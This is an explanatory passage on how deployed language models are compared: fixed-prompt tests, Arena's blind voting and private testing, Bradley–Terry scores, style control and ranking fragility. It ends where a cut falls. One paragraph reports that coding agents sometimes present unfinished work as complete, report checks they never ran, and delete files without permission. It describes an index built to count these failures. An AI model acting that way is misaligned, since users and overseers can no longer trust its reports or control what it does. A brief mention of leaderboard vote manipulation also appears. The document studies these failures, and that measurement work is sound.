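A panel works better against family preference, because each judge favours a different competitor. In a balanced panel, with one judge from each of Awuni and colleagues' four families, a competitor from any of those families has one related judge, so an average preference of 6.7 points adds only about 1.7 points to its overall support. These gains roughly cancel when two of the four families meet, but a competitor from a fifth family gets no such gain. When the researchers used panels in which one judge was related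 to one of the two competitors, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel. Favouritism does not explain all of this difference, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

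## How several deployed models are put side by side

A judge with none of these biases can still rank two chatbots wrongly if they answered under unequal conditions, for example if only one of them searched the web. Researchers collect answers for side-by-side comparison in two main ways. In a fixed-prompt test, they choose the questions in advance and send the same ones to every model. In blind voting, which Chatbot Arena uses, visitors ask whatever they like and choose between the answers of two unnamed models.

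### Keeping a fixed-prompt test fair

A fixed-prompt test makes the questions equal. The tester has to hold everything else equal too, or at least write it down.

| What to record | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Exact version, with its date | Providers update models without changing the name |
| Reasoning effort | A higher setting lets the model produce more reasoning before it answers, at a higher price |
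| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how much the answers vary between runs |
| Hidden instructions | They can set the tone, length and format of every answer |
| Tools | A model with web search can look up what another has to recall |
| Refusals | A declined question can count as a failure or drop out of the average |
| Number of runs | One lucky answer can decide a close comparison |

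Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks models on coding work that users gave them, and it lists several models at more than one setting. These are its figures for November 22:

| Model | Lower setting | Score | Median cost per task | Score at Max | Median cost at Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 1,315 | $4.71 | 1,380 | $8.60 |
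| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 1,244 | $1.55 | 1,329 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,232 | $0.80 | 1,241 | $2.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | 1,190 | $0.22 | 1,275 | $1.65 |

GPT-6.1 Sol is 42 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra when both run at the Medium setting, but 34 points behind when both run at Max. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at Max scores above Claude Opus 5.5 at High, although Opus leads when both run at the same setting.

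Running models at settings with the same name doesn't fully solve the problem, because each provider decides what "High" means. Some testers instead use each provider's default effort, as Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, does for every model in its benchmark. Most users get the default, but one provider's default may cost far more than another's. A tester could also match models on price. Sonnet at High and Terra at Max both cost about $1.60 a task, and at that price Terra leads by 31 points. Any of these choices is defensible if the tester reports it.

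Hidden instructions raise a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, one web-development comparison gave every model the same system prompt, a block of instructions that the user doesn't see. The prompt described the model as an expert engineer and offered a $1 million tip for a good job. Some models may respond to such a prompt better than others, and few users write anything like it.

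The way a tester scores refusals can change which model wins. Suppose models C and D each get 500 questions. C answers 400 correctly, gets 50 wrong and declines 50, while D answers 420 correctly and gets 80 wrong. If the tester counts refusals as failures, D wins by 84% to 80%. If the tester excludes them, C wins by 89% to 84%. The tester should publish the number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals for each model, since refusing is the right response to only some questions.

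The number of runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. In the Rails benchmark, Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs, or 83%. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 71% to 90%, so a model that completed 55 runs might be no better.

### Testing a service

Leaderboard entries are usually listed by model name, but testers query a service. The service includes the model's weights, the hardware and software that run them, the provider's hidden instructions and filters, and often a harness, the program that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. A change to any of these can change the answers.

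Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that some entries specify how a model is hosted or run. In September 2025, Arena listed the image generator Seedream 4 separately when an outside company, fal.ai, hosted it, because the hosting differed from the developer's own. In August 2026, Arena replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image generators, which came from fal.ai's version, with scores from the developer's service. Some coding entries name the harness as well as the model. When Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness, changing the harness sometimes changed the cost considerably even where success rates were similar.

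Most fixed-prompt tests use the provider's programming interface (API), while most people use an app, which may add other instructions, tools and safeguards. A test of one is therefore only indirect evidence about the other. Results can also become outdated quickly, since the provider can change the service the day after a test.

### One battle on Arena

With blind voting, the questions are realistic, but evaluators don't control them. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, is now called Arena, and its current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

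When a visitor submits a prompt to Arena, the site picks two models to answer it, a matchup called a battle. At least one of the models must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Public models usually have about the same chance of being picked, though Arena makes adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and for visitors' experience. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes.

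Arena discards battles in which an answer reveals which model wrote it, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena fits its Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes. A public model gets a place on the leaderboard once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Its developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. The model must then stay available for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it.

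No other model has to answer the visitor's question about the sky, so a model's score averages over thousands of different questions, and a developer can't prepare for a known list. But the score also depends on who visits the site and what they ask.

Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. These votes introduced two biases. People favoured the answer on the left, which suggests that position bias affects human voters as well as language-model judges. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them when it fits the scores.

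Hiding the models' names makes it harder, but not impossible, to vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found in an offline simulation that an attacker could shift the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The simulation assumed that the site had no bot protection or similar defences.

A new model can get a first estimate before all these votes are in. Since July 2026, Arena has offered AutoEval scores, which come from reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. These scores can reflect the reward models' biases.

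### Private tests and unequal access

Developers can also test models on Arena before release, under invented names. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model first. It then gives the developer the result privately and takes the model down. A developer may test several variants this way and release only one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is mainly about this practice. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. By sampling battles on the site, they identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had models on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few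 battles.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It said that LMArena's rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, including models that handle images, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of secret privilege but doesn't answer the objection that a developer with more variants gets more chances at a high score.

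The second complaint was about access to data. A developer that runs its model through its own interface receives a real user's prompt from each battle the model takes part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

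The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public weights but more restrictive licences. Together these add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

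To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with different shares from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues had already noted that Arena-Hard's results correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. The objection to the size of the effect is still fair, because a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that one model trained on Arena prompts would gain as much with human voters as with the judge.

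"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in LMArena's battles without notice, while LMArena officially listed 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. LMArena didn't dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it about 10 points up or down. The developer keeps the variant with the highest score. On average, that score is

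$$\text{expected best score} = \text{true score} + m_n \times \text{standard error}$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 variants therefore looks about 20 points better than it is. A real lead of 20 points would mean winning 53% of battles, so the illusion is small in absolute terms, but on a crowded leaderboard it can be worth several places.

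A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model reaches that level after about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, slightly more than Arena's minimum. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the top scorer among 50 equally good variants would be overrated by 14 points. LMArena estimated an 11-point overrating for 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

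Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, which their paper gives as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' scores would spread, and that this choice determines the size of the gain. The objection is correct, so both figures are better read as illustrations than as estimates.

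In a small test on the real LMArena site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. This is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting a model twice and publishing only the higher score.

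New votes correct the winning variant's inflated score, because the variant was lucky in its first 1,200 votes and there is no reason to expect that luck to continue. If Arena counts only votes cast after release, the expected error is zero. If it pools old and new votes, the expected error shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A 20-point error falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800.

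In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for the score of any model that went through anonymous testing. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. It had first proposed a narrower rule, which would have required 2,000 new votes for models released after more than ten parallel tests. The current rule covers all anonymously tested models but doesn't specify how many votes they need. On November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Neon ranked fourth in the Coding Index with a preliminary label, so its position could still change.

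Fresh votes don't remove every advantage of private testing. Suppose the 27 variants' true appeal to Arena's visitors and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring variant will then score about 28 points above the average one. Roughly half of that lead is real and will remain when new votes come in, while the rest is luck. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see overfitting, because the variant that visitors to one website like best may not be the best at other things.

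### The Llama 4 episode

The release of Llama 4 showed that the model ranked on a leaderboard can differ from the one people can download. The final version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that, after the 27 private tests, one model appeared publicly in second place on the leaderboard. Users then questioned the result. In an April 2025 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had been customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the publicly downloadable version and promised stricter rules.

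The score may well have been accurate for the experimental version of Llama 4, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model, so more votes couldn't have corrected the ranking.

Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

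The policy meets some of Singh and colleagues' other demands only in part:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant early |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed "subject to our system's constraints", with no number |
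| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule; a model can go if it is no longer accessible, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better rivals |
| Prefer battles that would reduce uncertainty most | Roughly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | A public list of retired models |

Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers whose models were tested, so a company that tests more variants gets more data. Arena is no longer the academic project it was in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This revenue doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but it is a good reason to want Arena to state its limits on private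 testing as numbers.

### From votes to behaviour

Votes on pairs of short answers provide little evidence of how well a model can build a website over an hour. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. In one week, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks, most often writing code.

There is no second answer to compare in these sessions. Arena assigns each session to a randomly chosen model, doesn't tell the user which one, and records what happens. The first leaderboard used five signals:

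- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint;
- steerability, meaning whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out;
- how quickly the model recovered from an error on the command line (called bash);
- whether the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models, then averages the differences into a "net improvement":

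$$\text{net improvement} = \bar{Y}_{\text{model}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{all models}}$$

If users confirmed success on 70% of model C's tasks and 62% of the average model's, C would score +8 points on that signal. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because no model systematically gets easier tasks or friendlier users. However, according to Arena, the system may switch to another model mid-session when a response is likely to fail. This weakens the comparison because the model that finishes a task isn't always the one that started it.

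The results now depend on which signals are chosen and exactly how each is defined, as they once depended on voters. Arena changed two definitions in autumn 2026. Until September 30, steerability counted only what happened after a correction. Suppose that in 100 turns model C needs 20 corrections and responds properly to 16, while model D needs 4 and responds properly to 3. Under the old rule, C would have scored 80% and D 75%, although D made a fifth as many mistakes. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time counts. Leaving aside the extra weight for repeated corrections, D would lead by about 96% to 80%. Arena said that the newest models need fewer corrections and that the old score had hidden this advantage.

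On October 12 Arena replaced the command-line signal. The old version measured how many turns a model took to recover from an error, so a model that made no errors got no credit. The new one, Bash Reliability, counts failures per command. A language model now judges the purpose and outcome of each command, because the simple rules used before had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted as a result, although the models themselves had not changed. Comparing scores from August with scores from November therefore requires the recalculated older figures that Arena has promised to publish.

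The two redefined signals now make up half of the headline score. Since November 18, the Agent Arena Index has given equal weight to task completion, praise against complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability, and has left out the signal for nonexistent tools. The weighting affects which model ranks first. In the Coding Index, which uses the same four signals, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at Max leads on task completion but ranks third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A model's score can also change when neither the model nor the definitions do, because a strong new model raises the average that every model is measured against.

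User feedback can also be misleading when agents misreport their work. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. A user who doesn't notice may thank the agent and mark the task as a success, which raises two of the four signals. In October 2026 Arena therefore added a separate Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of failure: acting beyond what the user asked for or permitted, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Arena used it to compare 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

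## How pairwise results become a ranking

Arena can average its agents' success rates directly, but it needs a further step to turn votes on pairs of answers into one score per model. Suppose there are three chatbots, C, D and E, and each pair is compared in 50 battles. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Pair | First chatbot wins | Ties | Second chatbot wins | First chatbot's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
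| C against D | 25 | 10 | 15 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| D against E | 24 | 12 | 14 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| C against E | 27 | 11 | 12 | 32.5 of 50 (65%) |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate means a lead of about 0.41 in log-odds. If C leads D by 0.41 and D leads E by 0.41, C should beat E 69% of the time. The actual figure is 65%, so no set of three scores fits all three results exactly. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded results as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

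$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, with ties as halves. This is the loss used to train reward models with its sign reversed.

A program can start with equal scores and improve them step by step. At equal scores, the formula predicts 50 wins for C in its 100 battles. C's actual total is 62.5, so the program raises its score. The program stops when every chatbot's predicted total matches its actual total, which happens here when C is 0.343 above D and D is 0.343 above E. The predicted win rates are 58.5% for C over D, 58.5% for D over E and 66.5% for C over E. On the chess scale, with D placed at 1,000, C scores 1,060 and E scores 940. The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary; Chatbot Arena fixed its scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114.

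How ties are counted affects the size of the gaps. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena's method, which counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. This is equivalent to the half-win rule. Leaving ties out would raise C's win rate against D from 60% to 62.5% (25 of 40). The gaps are also wider in the separate table Arena publishes without ties, where first place is 36 points ahead of tenth, compared with 29 in the main table.

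### Intervals and ranks

Another 50 battles per pair would give slightly different scores, so a leaderboard needs confidence intervals. Arena used to compute them by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the scores. It did this many times to see how much the scores varied. In July 2025, Arena switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

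A formula of this kind gives the following 95% intervals for the three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,060 | 1,018 to 1,102 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| D | 1,000 | 960 to 1,040 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| E | 940 | 899 to 981 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena's *Ranking method* gives the rule for the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. D's interval overlaps both other models' intervals, so D could rank anywhere from first to third.

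Two models aren't necessarily tied if their rank spreads overlap, although Arena says they are. C and E could both be second, but C's whole interval is above E's, so the votes clearly separate them. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie either. With 90 battles per pair and the same win rates, the intervals of C and D would still overlap slightly, even though C's 60-point lead over D would exceed its 53-point margin of error. To compare two particular models, it's better to calculate an interval for the difference between them.

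Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many votes. In one version of Arena's table for everyday chat, the leader had 1,526 points, give or take 10, from 4,273 votes. The runner-up had 1,522, give or take 5, from 20,779 votes. The tenth-place model had a rank spread of 4 to 21.

On November 22, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for everyday chat using 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first by 7 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of battles against the second-place model.

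Models also differ greatly in how many votes they have. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena has kept Bradley–Terry but now gives more weight to less common kinds of battles. This widens the intervals because the scores depend more on fewer votes.

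### Style control

The same calculation can include features of the answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each $z$ measures how much more of one feature answer A has than answer B. The four features are length in tokens, headings, bold text and lists. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on the vote, and the program estimates it together with the scores. The length difference, before a final rescaling, is

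$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where $L$ is an answer's length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

A ranking method can separate style from the rest of a model's appeal because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some comparisons and shorter in others. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer, the length effect is positive, and a model that always writes long answers gets less credit for its wins.

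Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249. An advantage of one unit on the rescaled length measure raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Lists had an effect of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the effect of lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length.

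The next table shows how five models' ranks changed:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up ranked between 4th and 18th. Users had been asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and style explains much of the difference.

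The corrected scores still don't measure substance alone, because style control, like length corrections for judges, can remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Randomised trials that vary only the style would settle this, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

Whoever builds the ranking also chooses which features to adjust for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary ranking, which doesn't adjust for style, the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

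### Two corrections from May 2026

Extra terms in the ranking calculation can also correct for the circumstances of a vote. In May 2026 Arena added two such terms to its text, vision, search and document rankings, to remove biases in votes from chats that began with one model and were converted to side-by-side comparisons. One term corrects for a response being on the left, and the other corrects for a model being from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

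Suppose the left-hand position adds 0.10 to a model's log-odds of winning, and coming from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns adds 0.20. If two equally strong models meet and the one on the left has both advantages, the formula gives it a 57% chance of winning instead of 50%. A win therefore raises its score less than it otherwise would, and a loss lowers it more.

Correcting for position is easy to defend, since an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Correcting for a shared company is more debatable. Someone who chose to chat with a Claude model may like how Claude models write, and another Claude model may continue the conversation more smoothly. Both would be real advantages for that user. But Arena's ranking is meant for everyone, and without the correction, a company would gain points because people already chat with its models often.

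Votes from converted chats also come from longer and harder requests than ordinary votes do, and those requests are more often about coding. They include no ties, because Arena doesn't use a vote if the person skips the choice. Extra terms for position and company don't correct for the different mix of prompts.

### Contests between related models

Even a perfectly fitted score can give the wrong odds for a particular pair of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They compared pairs' head-to-head results with what each pair's results against other models implied.

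Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 battles that produced a winner between it and Llama 3 8B, a smaller model of the same generation. Their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. In log-odds, the actual lead was ln(0.647/0.353), or about 0.61, and the expected lead was ln(0.603/0.397), or about 0.42, so the actual lead was about 1.45 times the expected one.

To measure the pattern across all pairs, the researchers added a multiplier, $k$, to the formula:

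$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

The likely reason is that related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Suppose an answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that varies from prompt to prompt. When two models' random parts rise and fall together, they largely cancel in a comparison, so the better model wins more consistently. If the correlation between the random parts is $\rho$ for related models and $\rho_0$ for unrelated ones, then

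$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 requires a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. The effect was also larger when two models worded and formatted their answers more similarly, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The multipliers above leave out ties, which people called in 44% of battles between versions of one model and 35% of battles between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Related models are harder to tell apart, but when people do choose, they agree more often on which is better. A set of votes from 2025 suggested the same effect but was too small to confirm it for each kind of pair separately.

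After a correction for related models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one, and no model's score changed by more than 8 points. About 89% of votes were on pairs of unrelated models, so comparisons of related models had little influence on the scores.

The scores misstate win rates between new and old versions of a model, so the error matters more to a developer comparing the two. Direct votes between the versions avoid this problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes typically gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, however many there were.

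### How two votes changed the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In one Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, they needed to remove only two, or 0.003%. GPT-4-1106-preview then moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

Both votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. A vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in an even contest.

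Even so, one vote barely changes a model's score. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing a loss of strength 0.9 raises the score by roughly 0.9 / (5,000 × 0.2), or 0.0009, where 0.2 is a typical value of the predicted chance of winning times the chance of losing. That is about 0.16 points on the chess scale. Removing two such votes raises the score by about a third of a point, which can change the leader only when the top two models are almost tied.

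The other datasets support this explanation:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, prompted judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

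A few games can decide which basketball team ranks first, even though the results aren't subjective. Rankings based on prompted judges weren't consistently more or less fragile than those based on human judgments. MT-Bench's ranking was much less fragile. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert graders and carefully written questions helped. Its six models also differed widely in ability, which makes it easier to determine which is best.

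These tests search for the most damaging votes, so they don't measure how often a ranking is wrong by chance. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same 97% of the time. A swap between the top two models doesn't matter to readers who treat them as a group.

Confidence intervals help but don't remove the problem. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by intervals, allowing several to share first place, they had to remove 29 votes to change the group at the top. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a stricter standard, requiring one model to overtake another by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes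 as a simple swap of places. An interval shows how much a score would vary with a new random sample of votes, not whether a few unusual votes decided the order. Because close rankings are fragile, people can manipulate them by adding votes of their own.

### Rankings against a fixed baseline

Human votes take time to collect, so researchers built automatic rankings, such as AlpacaEval (2023) and Arena-Hard (2024), to predict Arena's. In both, a prompted judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. A model's score is its win rate against that baseline, so adding a model takes only one set of comparisons.

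AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from 2023. When new models beat a baseline on nearly every prompt, their win rates all fall near 100%, so these scores are a poor way to rank the best models of 2026. Arena-Hard's prompts remain useful for other purposes, such as Ayyagari's test of repeated verdicts.

A fixed baseline has a further weakness that a newer baseline wouldn't cure. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot F to G on 55% of prompts, G to H on 55%, and H to F on 55%. These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each choice of baseline gives a different winner:

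| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | H (55%) | F (50%) | G (45%) |
| G | F (55%) | G (50%) | H (45%) |
| H | G (55%) | H (50%) | F (45%) |

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found cycles on 4% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in ability and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, however similar the three models were.

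Position bias caused some of the cycles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced them on prompts where the order of the answers did not affect its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties increased both position bias and the number of cycles.

Averaged over all the prompts, no three models formed a complete cycle, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

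Small mismatches like this are enough to reorder models with similar scores. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings.

A round-robin tournament compares every model with every other, so there is no need to choose a baseline. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. In the example of F, G and H, all three would get the same score, which is a fair summary of a cycle but doesn't show which model beats which.

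To test the method, Xu and colleagues compared its ranking with Chatbot Arena's:

| Ranking method | Correlation with Arena, no length correction | Correlation with Arena, length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| Round-robin tournament | 0.854 | 0.964 |

The tournament helped, but correcting for length helped much more. Part of that larger gain was to be expected, because the reference Arena ranking had style control, which also corrects for length.

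In a full tournament, a new model has to meet every other model, which means 19 opponents on a list of 20 and 426 on a list as long as Arena's 427. The researchers therefore also tried a method that needs fewer comparisons, similar to the Swiss system in chess tournaments. A new model first meets one from the middle of the ranking, then a stronger or weaker one depending on the result, and so on until its place is clear. This takes 5 sets of comparisons for 20 models and 9 for 427. Most of the later opponents are close to the new model in strength, and cycles are most common among such models, but the final rankings agreed with Arena's almost exactly as well as those from the full tournament.

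## What comparison shows about hallucination

Answers that people or judges like can still contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. To compare models on hallucination, a tester needs a way to identify these statements. This is fairly easy when a question has one short answer that somebody has looked up, but much harder when the answer is a page of advice.

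### A closed-book test with credit for abstaining

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of the easier kind for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. A software agent wrote 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question asks for something short, such as a date, name or number, and should have only one correct answer. The agent reworded or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

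The researchers also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. The test therefore measures how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, and its error rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation.

The test is closed-book, so the model gets no documents or web search. In the prompt, the model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. A second model then compares the reply with a reference answer and marks it as correct, partially correct, wrong or abstained. One question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu (British thermal units). A reply of 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. A reply of 25 is partially correct, which doesn't change the score.

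Two measures come out of these counts:

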